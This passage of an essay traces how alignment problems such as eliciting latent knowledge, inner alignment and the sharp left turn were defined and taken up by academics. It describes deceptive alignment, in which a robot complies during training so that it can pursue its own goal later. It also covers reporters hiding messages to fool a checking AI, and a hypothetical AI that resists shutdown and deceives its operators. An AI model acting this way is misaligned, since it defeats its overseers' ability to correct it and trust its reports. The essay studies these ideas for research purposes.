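Other strategies change which reporters the training favours. For example, the builder might penalise complexity, because a human simulator must model all of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But if the predictor is large and strange enough, that mapping may be more complex than the model of the human.

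The builder might instead favour reporters that answer early in the predictor's calculation, because the simulator needs the footage, which the predictor calculates last. The breaker responds with a scenario in which a thief first rigs the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then calculate that people will believe the diamond is safe before it calculates whether the theft takes place. A reporter that answers as early as possible will therefore say the diamond is safe, whether or not it is stolen.

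No strategy in the report survives the game. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### What the report defines and what it leaves to judgement

An appendix states the problem more formally. It begins with a model, a measure of how badly the model performs (its "loss"), and a training procedure. A solution has to change the model so that it can also answer questions in ordinary language. The new model must also meet three measurable requirements: it must take about as long to run as the original, perform about as well at the original task, and take a similar amount of computation to train.

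The remaining and most important condition is that the model must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. Christiano and colleagues said they had no formal definition of this condition and did not expect one until someone solved the problem. Until then, they wrote, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment."

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does give informal criteria. To defeat a strategy, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. The best evidence that it knows is that it correctly predicts an event's visible effects while denying that the event happened. Some feature of the model's calculation should also correlate reliably with the fact in question, and that correlation should help the model perform well. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that a case meeting all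 these criteria would be compelling, but does not claim that they define knowledge.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also works out one example almost completely, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor reasons about individual cells, while the humans see only how many cells are alive in large blocks and think in terms of moving objects. Both reporters are a few lines of code. Nothing in the example is vague, since each object the humans think about corresponds to an exact pattern of cells. But nobody could say in general what a correct translation is, or even why one should exist.

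The objects are mostly exact, and so are many of the conditions, but the test of success is not. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" defended the informal test by arguing that every strategy so far had failed in obvious ways. We can see without a theory of knowledge that a reporter is wrong if it says the diamond is safe while the predictor is tracking the thief's escape.

This defence may have made the problem less attractive to philosophers, because Christiano and colleagues raised several questions from philosophy and explained why they were leaving each one aside. They saw it as an advantage of their approach that they did not have to get stuck on philosophical questions about knowledge. They discussed the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is the same after someone has replaced every plank, and concluded that research on ELK should mostly ignore such borderline cases. They also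 described an AI that understands viruses and has to answer people who blame disease on bad air, and said that clarifying the right answer there would be a problem for philosophy and not for machine learning.

### A prize for beating the breaker

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new strategies. The rules, set out in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, partly made up for the missing definition. Entrants could win $5,000 without solving the problem if they proposed a strategy that survived all the counterexamples ARC had listed, so that defeating it would take a new one. A really promising new idea could earn $50,000. Entrants filled in a template and could email ARC a rough outline to find out whether it might qualify. ARC admitted that the rules were not fully precise and said it would award prizes at its discretion.

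The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded a total of $274,000, with 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. About 28% of the proposals received money, but none won the top prize. An earlier, more open-ended alignment prize attracted a total of 99 entries over four rounds, according to the Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* entry.

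A problem without a formal test of success can therefore attract a lot of work if the rules are clear enough and the organisers pay. Whether ELK attracted outsiders is less clear, because ARC's results post does not give the entrants' professions. The 197 proposals also need not have come from 197 people. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* records 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round, and it names most of the winners but does not give their backgrounds. One of them, Jacob Hilton, later became ARC's vice-president of research, as *Returning to ARC* mentions. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board.

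Karnofsky had also advertised the contest on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, and ARC took questions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. People who read these sites were the most likely to hear about the prize. The rules also favoured machine learning researchers. ARC doubted that better training data could solve the problem and was most interested in proposals to examine the model's internals and change what its training rewarded.

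Without a formal test of success, ARC's awards depended on how much the judges thought they had to assume to defeat a proposal. Many entrants proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, because honest answers ought to be useful. A dishonest reporter could get around this by hiding messages in its choice of words. ARC thought this trick would almost always be available, so proposals vulnerable to it earned only a $1,000 honourable mention. Other entrants ruled out the simple version, which forced ARC to imagine a reporter that hid messages in details people could not check, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial new assumption and awarded those entrants prizes of at least $5,000. The judges acknowledged "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

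One entrant disputed the counterexample to his proposal in the comments. He wanted to train a model to predict the predictor's state from a question and an answer, then use the rules of probability to run it backwards and find the most likely answer. ARC admitted that it had misremembered the proposal, described how it now understood it, and asked for pseudocode. The entrant listed the steps and asked whether that was precise enough, and ARC found that some details were still open. They were arguing about what the algorithm was, and the meaning of "knowledge" did not come up, which supports ARC's view that it could get a long way without defining the term.

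The contest did not solve the problem. The quality of the entries surprised ARC, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, put the chance of a full worst-case solution at about one in three.

### Looking for truth inside language models

A year after the ARC report, machine learning researchers turned the question into an experiment. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (December 2022), Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt asked whether they could find out what a language model represents as true without using its answers or telling it which answers were right.

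Their method takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The model processes both versions, and the researchers record its internal activations, the numbers it computes along the way. They then train a simple "probe", which turns each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true. Let p be its output for the "yes" version and q its output for the "no" version. The probe is trained to make this quantity small:

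(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the total is 0.01. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25, and if both are 0.9, it is 1.45.

Burns and colleagues tested this on six models and ten sets of questions. On average, the probe was 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. It also remained accurate when they prompted the model to give wrong answers, so the model's activations could contain correct information that its output did not.

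Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, two philosophers who work on belief and rational choice, replied about seven months later with *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), which *Philosophical Studies* published the next year. They tested this method and another that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had published in April 2023, which trains probes on statements labelled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell's probes often failed when Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" into the kind of statement the probes had been trained to classify. Burns and colleagues' probes could achieve a low score on the formula above and still be poor at telling true statements from false ones.

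Their conceptual objection is that properties other than truth also satisfy the formula. Suppose a probe detects whether most people would accept a statement. It will give 1 to "the Earth orbits the Sun" and 0 to its negation, for a perfect score of zero. It will also score zero on a popular misconception, where its answers are wrong. Such a probe is essentially the human simulator. Burns had anticipated part of the worry and argued in a forum post that a model would probably contain only a few such truth-like features, which people could sort through.

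Levinstein and Herrmann left open whether language models have beliefs. They argued that keeping track of the truth may be a good way to predict text, just as it may have helped animals survive, so whether a model does it is a question for experiments. They were replying to some critics who had argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot have beliefs.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four conditions for treating something inside a model as a belief. It should be accurate on matters the model can be expected to get right. It should be coherent, so that it does not treat a statement and its negation as both likely. It should work the same way across subjects. The model should also use it to produce its output. This last condition resembles the ARC report's criterion that the relevant feature must help the model perform well. Philosophers were now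 trying to supply the definition that the ARC report lacked.

But the experiment left out the hardest part of the original problem. Researchers can measure a probe's accuracy only on questions whose answers they know, while ELK is about questions that people would get wrong. A probe that passes every available test may still be reporting what people believe. ARC also wanted a strategy that works for any predictor, whereas this method looks for a simple pattern that a particular model may or may not contain. EleutherAI, a machine learning group that took up the problem, describes it on its page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* as recovering what a system knows when humans don't know it themselves.

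### From "reasons" to a conjecture about circuits

ARC pursued another idea from its report. The direct translator and the human simulator may both give consistent answers, the translator because the predictor is consistent and the simulator because it looks for a story that fits the footage. A developer who could detect which reason applied could tell them apart. Christiano and colleagues said this was probably the approach that excited them most, but admitted that they had no good account of what a "reason" is.

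The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then tried to make the notion mathematical. It described its next paper, on formalising the presumption of independence, as central to its approach to ELK. In 2023, it formulated a conjecture based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics should have an explanation. It published this in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which says that ARC's confidence in its research agenda depends at least partly on the conjecture.

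The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn one string of bits into another of the same length so that the input can always be recovered. A circuit on strings of length 3n has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output also ending in n zeros.

For a circuit that scrambles its input thoroughly, this would be very unlikely to happen by chance. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a one in a thousand chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would therefore expect about a thousand such cases, and the probability of finding none is less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰.

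The conjecture states that there is an efficient checking procedure V, which receives a circuit and a string of advice, such that:

1. for every circuit with property P, some reasonably short piece of advice makes V accept the circuit;
2. for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

"Efficient" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the length of the advice grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The advice serves as the reason, but it need not be a proof, because V may wrongly accept a few circuits. If V could make no mistakes, the conjecture would imply that every circuit with the property has a short proof of it, which complexity theorists generally doubt.

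The conjecture is crisp in the sense used here, because it is clear what would prove or refute it, and the discussion was correspondingly specific. Hilton said ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits had property P, since having P would then no longer be an outrageous coincidence. Neyman, who wrote ARC's post, pointed out that someone might refute the conjecture without producing a particular circuit on which V fails.

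Within about a month, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proved on the Alignment Forum that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. An academic response came after about eight months, when Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proposed replacing circuits with randomly weighted neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. For a coincidence to be surprising, the network's outputs for different inputs must be nearly independent. They proved that in very wide networks with natural settings, this happens exactly when the activation function, the rule each unit applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard bell curve. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, averages about 0.4, so it meets the condition only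 if that average is subtracted from its output.

Scott Aaronson, a well-known complexity theorist at the University of Texas, had already worked on AI safety at OpenAI and had written a paper on quantum money with Christiano in 2012. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes another case of involvement through personal contact, a two-week stay at ARC at the invitation of a physics postdoc. The group remained small. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on this line of research.

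The conjecture does not involve humans, questions or honest answers. Someone can therefore work on it without knowing anything about the vault, but this also limits what a proof would achieve. The conjecture is that good advice exists, and it includes no method for finding that advice. A proof would encourage ARC to keep looking for explanations of what neural networks do, but an AI that reports what it knows would still be a long way off.

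### Which version the outsiders answered

The original report reached universities, and an AI discussion group at Oregon State University, for example, put it on its agenda. But the academic philosophers and the complexity theorist discussed here published on the restatements, while much of the discussion of the original took place on LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page and in the contest. The main uncertainty is who entered the contest, because some entrants may have been academics with no previous connection to the field.

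Levinstein and Herrmann replied to Burns and colleagues after seven months, whereas the first articles on the shutdown problem in philosophy journals appeared about nine years after it was posed, even though its formal model was much closer to decision theory than anything in the language model experiment. Timing probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI released ChatGPT a week before the experiment appeared, and by the following summer many philosophers were interested in language models. Levinstein also had ties to alignment research, having already written a paper on decision theory with Nate Soares of MIRI.

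A better definition of knowledge can't explain the reply either, because Burns and colleagues did not offer one. They provided a method that other people could run, and claimed it found something like knowledge. Levinstein and Herrmann could test the method, show where it failed, and argue about whether the claim followed. ARC had also given philosophers a concept to clarify, but had told them in its report that the work could wait.

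## Inner alignment and the sharp left turn: names whose meaning stayed in dispute

Inner alignment reached academics in a more promising form than ELK did. The paper that defined it was a preprint that explained its terms in the text and ended with a glossary. If outsiders had stayed away because of blogs or unexplained jargon, this paper should have attracted some. "The sharp left turn" is a harder case because it comes from a forum post that its author did not much like.

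### A trained system with an objective of its own

Engineers choose a measure of success, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until it scores well, so no one writes the network's behaviour line by line. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) pointed out that this can involve two searches. The training algorithm searches for a network that scores well, and that network may also search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best one.

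"Risks from Learned Optimization" called the training algorithm the "base optimizer" and its measure of success the "base objective". A trained network that itself searches for ways to meet a goal is a "mesa-optimizer" ("mesa" is supposed to be the opposite of "meta"), and the goal it uses is its "mesa-objective". The mesa-objective is whatever goal happened to produce good scores in training, not one a programmer chose. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want.

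Suppose an agent earns a point for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will get the same score. If the programmers then put the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may skilfully find its way to a red object instead of a door.

Hubinger and colleagues were most worried about "deceptive alignment", in which a mesa-optimizer works out what the training rewards and complies to keep its own objective from being changed. In their example, a robot is supposed to go to corner A but wants to go to corner B. It will make five trips, and the first two are training. If it goes to B during training, the training algorithm will make it go to A on every later trip, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both training trips, it can go to B on the remaining three.

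"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives three conditions for deceptive alignment. The mesa-optimizer must care about what happens after its next modification, know that something is selecting it for a particular objective, and expect the threat of modification to end.

The robot may have a reason to misbehave even if it cannot tell training from deployment. Hubinger and colleagues compared its situation to the absent-minded driver, a puzzle in decision theory about a driver who cannot tell which of two exits he has reached. If the robot always goes to B, it gets there once before training corrects it. If it tosses a coin on every trip, it reaches B slightly more often, an average of 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 1.125 times. A decision theorist would recognise this problem at once, but it comes about thirty pages into the paper, and the glossary lists thirteen terms for the first section.

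### What counts as optimising

Most of these definitions depend on the word "optimizer". Hubinger and colleagues defined it as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer searched for a way to do that.

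The definition is easy to apply to bottle caps but much harder to apply to trained networks. A chess program that compares thousands of possible moves is clearly searching, and a table of memorised answers is not. But a network might contain many rules of thumb that together act much like a search. Someone then has to decide how much comparing of options counts as search, and what it takes for an objective to be "represented" in millions of numbers. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that there was "no general and precise definition of 'optimizer'". Researchers could also see little of what went on inside neural networks, so they thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer.

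They worried about a system that steers steadily towards an unsafe goal, and they assumed that search would lead to such a goal, but they said in a footnote that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for this. Because of this more basic uncertainty, a critic could accept every entry in the glossary and still doubt that it identifies the dangerous systems.

The paper also has some mathematics, which shows how notation can leave this kind of gap open. Hubinger and colleagues measured optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Suppose that training supplies P bits in total and that the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs different behaviour. Let x be the number of bits that the trained system supplies by searching for itself in each situation, and f(x) the number of bits training must spend to produce a system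 that can do this. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Training divides its remaining effort among all the situations, while the system's own search applies in full to whichever one it is in. If P were 100 and f(x) were x², the best value of x would be 1 with two kinds of situation and 5 with ten, so more varied environments should favour systems that search. But Hubinger and colleagues conceded that N, the number of kinds of situation, was somewhat vague, because one can divide an environment into situations at several levels of detail. They offered the formula as a sketch of an argument, and nobody could have used it to calculate whether a real network would become a mesa-optimizer.

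By the standard used here, inner alignment was still an informal framing in 2019, because its many definitions did not settle what its main object was.

### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) asked whether a system could keep its skills in a new situation but behave as if it had the wrong goal. They could answer this without looking inside the network.

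Their best-known experiment uses a video game called CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), and the only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

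The agent received the reward only when it got the coin, so the reward was not the problem. But in training, going right earned the same score as getting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it in the test. They also tested whether an agent that always ran to the end of the level had learned to reach the wall there or to move right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Yet the "critic", the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall. Two parts of the system had learned different wrong goals, which makes it harder to say that the system had learned a single objective.

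Other people could also try to fix the failure and measure how well they had done. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. This was only slightly better than a baseline agent's 55.50%, since an agent can run into the coin by accident. The paper presents a method for learning the right goal, and describes an agent using it turning back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck.

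A formal definition came after the experiment. David Krueger, the AI professor who told Transformer that most academics had thought alignment "very fringe", joined the project after its first preprint and proposed one. It compares two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. On the first, the system is an agent pursuing some reward R. On the second, it is a "device" d that follows a fixed rule and has no goal. Averaging over all the possible rewards and devices gives two probabilities:

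p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R), summed over rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d), summed over devices d.

Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns little reward in the test and the first probability is, on average, higher than the second. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability above 99.9% that a system heading for the goal's old location was an agent, but only about 7% for a system that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues admitted that the method has limited practical use because sensible priors over goals are hard to choose and the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

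### A goal without anything inside

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gave a broader definition that applies to any learning system. A model is capable of a task if a little further training or prompting would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in a new situation, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead. The model does not have to represent the goal internally or want anything.

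In one of their examples, they showed a language model ten sums, each with two unknown numbers that the model had to ask the user for before answering. When they then gave it "6 + 2", it asked what 6 was. It could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as if its task were to ask at least one question first. In another case, which they had not set up on purpose, an agent in a simulated world had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When researchers replaced the expert with a guide that always chose the wrong order, the agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly.

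This version can be tested, but it too leaves some terms open. Shah and colleagues called their definition of a capability provisional. They also required the unintended goal to be a "non-trivial" task, but did not say what counts as trivial. The restriction matters because, as Hubinger and colleagues had noticed, even a bottle cap perfectly achieves the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. The definition also does not predict which goal a system will learn. Shah and colleagues built many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

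More importantly, the behavioural version omits what made the original problem frightening. Shah and colleagues explained the danger using two systems that behave identically in training. One does the task as intended, while the other has a different goal and is waiting for a chance to pursue it. Their definition can identify the second system only once its behaviour changes. Hubinger and colleagues had defined a mesa-optimizer by its internal structure, so in principle someone could find one before it did anything wrong. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged the difference, writing that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization".

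*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) kept the behavioural definition but reintroduced "internally-represented goals" alongside it. These include goals that a network has learned only implicitly, which again raised the question of what it means to represent a goal. Hubinger later turned to experiments. In AXRP's *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview, he said that talk about possible failures had not been very grounded because AI systems had not been capable of them. Now that they were, researchers could deliberately build a system with a particular failure and study it.

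### One glossary, several meanings

Later papers did not settle how the two problems are related.

| Work | How mesa-optimization relates to goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues (2022) | It is one type of goal misgeneralization |
| Langosco and colleagues (2021) | The two are distinct, and either can occur without the other |
| *The Veto Variable* (2026) | They are two separate routes to an unintended goal |

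Langosco and colleagues added that if mesa-optimization is defined broadly enough, goal misgeneralization might be equivalent to misaligned mesa-optimization, which brings back the question of what counts as optimising. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reserves the term "goal misgeneralization" for a correct goal learned in the wrong setting, and describes mesa-optimization as a route that may conceal itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that goal misgeneralization also includes reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own reward.

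The names also kept changing. Writers outside academia had discussed the underlying worry since at least 2016, under names such as "optimization daemons" and "inner optimizers". Hubinger and colleagues introduced "mesa-optimization" partly to replace "optimization daemons", which they found misleading. Langosco and colleagues first called their subject "objective robustness failure", then adopted Shah's term to avoid having two names for one phenomenon. A newcomer who searched for only one of these names would have missed part of the discussion.

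### Who took up inner alignment

The preprint did lead to academic work. Langosco and colleagues came mostly from the universities of Cambridge, Tübingen and Edinburgh, and published their paper at a leading machine learning conference in 2022. But they had met through the AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to work on alignment, which also helped fund them. They thanked Hubinger and Shah for guidance. One of their maze experiments implemented an idea from a forum post by Hubinger, and another, in which an agent collects keys it does not need, came from a different post. For people with these contacts, publication on a forum was no obstacle. They also started before the formal definition existed, so it cannot have attracted them.

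Philosophers had good reason to be interested, since they have long argued about what it takes to have a goal. Shah and colleagues based their definition on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the idea that we can treat something as having beliefs and goals if doing so helps us predict what it will do. But they were machine learning researchers using philosophy, so their paper doesn't show a philosopher taking up the problem. Hubinger and colleagues thanked the philosopher Toby Ord for feedback, but Ord was already close to the field, since he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and had helped found effective altruism.

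Thornley's work on the shutdown problem is a better example. He doubts whether an agent penalised for manipulation would learn to avoid it in general, which is a question about goal misgeneralization. He came to it by asking which condition of a theorem a designer might be able to break, without needing the concept of a mesa-optimizer. Inner alignment also covers much of what his theorems leave out. Counting only philosophers who write about "mesa-optimization" could leave him out. This favours missing definitions over venue as the explanation, because he reached the problem through an exact statement of a related one.

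### The sharp left turn

In June 2022, Soares, who was first author on *Corrigibility*, published a forum post called *A central AI alignment problem*. He wrote at the top that he had cut it from a longer piece with help from a colleague, Rob Bensinger, and that he was "not terribly happy with it" but thought it was better than nothing.

Soares expected some team to eventually build an AI whose abilities extend far beyond its training, enough to master subjects such as physics and bioengineering. He called this change a sharp left turn and predicted that whatever had kept the system aligned until then would not extend to the new situations.

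He imagined a company that trains an AI in many simulated worlds. The AI learns to pursue goals that its operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to leave the landscape intact in Minecraft. It also gives good answers to moral questions, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. When the AI's abilities grow rapidly, what it learned about thinking accurately still works, but its willingness to be shut down does not last, and it starts to deceive people when that is useful.

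His main reason is that every capable system learns roughly the same lessons about how to reason from the world, so very different kinds of training should lead to similar abilities. Nothing comparable pushes a system towards the goals its developers had in mind, because good reasoning is useful for almost any goal. Most goals also give a system a reason to stay in operation, which works against the habits its developers tried to instil.

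Soares relied heavily on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection gave apes hunger and sexual desire because those drives led them to leave more descendants. When humans became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms.

Soares tried to prove little of this in the post, and at one point wrote that he was summarising his claim "instead of arguing for it". LessWrong's *sharp left turn* entry defines the term in one sentence, as abilities generalising across many domains while earlier alignment properties do not. This definition mentions neither speed nor danger, although "sharp" suggests speed and Soares's account includes both. One post on the Alignment Forum's list for the subject asks how the term is defined.

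### Separate claims and what would count against them

Four DeepMind researchers tried to make the idea more definite that August. *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika, Varma and colleagues, 2022) divided it into three main claims and two optional ones. (Vika is Victoria Krakovna's forum name.) All four also co-wrote Shah's seven-author paper on goal misgeneralization, which came out two months later.

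They did not give a test for each claim, but once the claims are separated, readers can say what would count against each one.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. An AI's abilities will generalise to many domains it was not trained for | Ever more capable systems still need specific training for each new domain |
| 1a (optional). They will do so in all domains at once | Abilities in different domains improve at clearly different times |
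| 1b (optional). They will do so in a sudden jump | Performance rises smoothly through the whole range, including on tests fine enough to show small gains |
| 2. Alignment techniques that worked before will fail during the change | A technique developed on weaker systems still works after the change, or someone proves that it does not depend on how capable the system is |
| 3. Humans will be unable to intervene | Developers notice such a change and stop or correct the system in time |

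Researchers can collect evidence on claim 1 and its two variants while AI systems are still fairly safe. They can test claims 2 and 3 directly only during the change, when a mistake might be disastrous. A proof would avoid this difficulty for claim 2, but it would need a precise account of what the technique is supposed to preserve. That would be a well-defined task for a theorist, and it is close to what Soares and colleagues tried to do for shutdown in 2015.

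Soares anticipated the complaint that his view could not be refuted. He replied that a language model's good answers to moral questions were not much evidence either way, and that he was mentioning such results in advance so that nobody could later accuse him of ignoring them. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might AI systems that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. But he could not specify those levels and only hoped to recognize them. He admitted that, inconveniently, people who doubted his model would probably go on doubting it until it was too late.

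The division into claims helped its authors as well as their readers. One of them, a specialist in AI safety, later wrote that the exercise had helped them understand the idea "better (or at all)". In the same comment, they compared the sharp left turn with the account of AI risk more widely accepted in the field. That account needs claims 1 and 3 and a weaker form of claim 2, but not 1a or 1b. Showing that progress will be gradual would therefore refute claim 1b without addressing most of the concern.

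Vika and colleagues still wrote for people who knew the field. They supported several claims with only a few words and a numbered reference to a list by Yudkowsky. One of these entries gives "consequentialism" as a possible core of intelligence. A moral philosopher would take this to mean the view that an act's rightness depends on its consequences, but in alignment it means choosing actions for their predicted effects, whatever one's goals are. The term confused forum readers too. In an exchange that appears with *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library*, someone asks what "consequentialist" means, learns that it has nothing to do with the moral theory, and asks whether this is a new definition.

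### Whether abilities or alignment generalise further

Pope (2023) argued against the analogy between human evolution and AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but most of it is lost when they die, and natural selection passes on only slight changes in inherited traits. Human culture allowed learning to accumulate across generations. On this view, humans pulled ahead because culture removed an obstacle peculiar to evolution, and AI training has no similar obstacle.

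Other critics thought, contrary to Soares, that alignment would generalise further than abilities. People usually know what they want long before they know how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to create a deadly plague can still firmly oppose creating one. An AI that learned human preferences could therefore apply them to things that neither it nor anyone else could yet do.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes tried to reconcile the two sides in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. He thought they assumed different things about how closely people would supervise AI. If humans take part in every step, they can say what they want each time a new possibility arises. But human scientists generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them without a teacher. An AI that could do this by itself would keep finding options its training had never covered, and Byrnes doubted that its good intentions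 would survive so much change.

Byrnes agreed that evolution was a poor analogy and replaced it with a story. An engineer with godlike powers designs humans 100,000 years ago, giving them a taste for sweet food and a dislike of pain so that they will reproduce successfully. When she comes back today, she finds ice cream, video games and birth control. Her design still works as she built it, but she could not have predicted the results. Byrnes thought it was an important objection that AI developers, unlike her, can test and monitor what they build, but he ended up mostly pessimistic.

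Byrnes used "sharp left turn" to mean the change to open-ended learning without human help. He argued that this change had not happened yet, so nobody could settle the dispute by observing existing language models. In the DeepMind version, abilities spread to new domains, which need not involve open-ended learning.

The difference led to a misunderstanding in the comments. One reader argued that AI would improve gradually because better performance requires so much more computing power. Byrnes answered that his point was not about speed. The reader explained that "sharp left turn" made him think of something getting out of control overnight. Byrnes told him that if he was now thinking of AI systems improving their own design, he had still misunderstood. Both of them knew the field well. Byrnes had described his intended audience as people very familiar with alignment debates and had warned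 of "lots of unexplained jargon".

### Naming a problem before defining it

Naming a problem before defining it can reasonably be defended. Researchers may need a way to refer to a problem while they work out what it is. If so, demanding a definition at the start would rule out the discussion that might produce one. Soares wanted his post to direct new researchers to a problem he thought almost everybody was ignoring, and a rough description was better for that purpose than none.

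Inner alignment supports this defence. People argued about "daemons" for several years before Hubinger and colleagues turned the arguments into a framework, which others then used to design an experiment. The framework never had a satisfactory definition of an optimizer, but it distinguished a failure of skill from a failure of goal, and this was enough for someone to think of moving the coin. Progress on the sharp left turn is harder to find. The 2022 restatement clarified what people disagreed about, but they kept using the name for different things.

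*Sharp Left Turn*, a post that defends Soares's idea, partly blames readers. It says that people in the field read him and completely missed his claim that specific dynamics would break alignment as abilities grew. On this account, Soares had made a definite claim all along. But if specialists regularly missed it, a philosopher or decision theorist with less background could hardly be expected to find it.

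An outsider has to know which claim to assess. A biologist might show that the analogy with evolution fails, and a decision theorist might dispute that most goals give an agent a reason to resist shutdown. Either could be right and still be told that the sharp left turn was about something else. Such replies make even criticism unrewarding, though it is usually the easiest way to engage with a vague idea.

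A term's disputed meaning matters less to people who can ask the author what he meant. Langosco and colleagues could discuss their experiments with Hubinger and Shah, so they did not have to rely on the glossary. A philosopher who found the term "sharp left turn" in a search would probably have had only the post to rely on.

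## The same idea before and after it was rewritten for academics

Researchers have sometimes rewritten a forum idea for philosophers. Comparing the two versions is a better test of whether definitions, vocabulary and venue matter than comparing different problems, because the subject stays about equally difficult. ELK and inner alignment changed considerably when researchers restated them. Two other ideas changed less: functional decision theory (FDT), a proposed rule for rational choice, and the argument that advanced AI will probably be catastrophic for humanity.

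### From forum posts to functional decision theory

FDT grew out of discussions on LessWrong. In 2009, Wei Dai proposed what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent follows a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to every situation. It chooses the policy that had the highest expected value before it observed anything. In 2010, Yudkowsky described timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if its choice determined the result of its calculation everywhere that calculation takes place.

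*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), written as a philosophy paper, presented a successor to the two earlier theories. It compared the new theory with evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news, and causal decision theory, which recommends the act that would have the best effects.

Their first test was Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the player to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

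An evidential decision theorist treats her choice as evidence of what the predictor did:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

She therefore takes one box. A causal decision theorist reasons that her choice cannot change what is already in the box. If p is the probability that it holds $1,000,000, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is. The predictor can anticipate this reasoning, so the causal decision theorist usually gets only $1,000.

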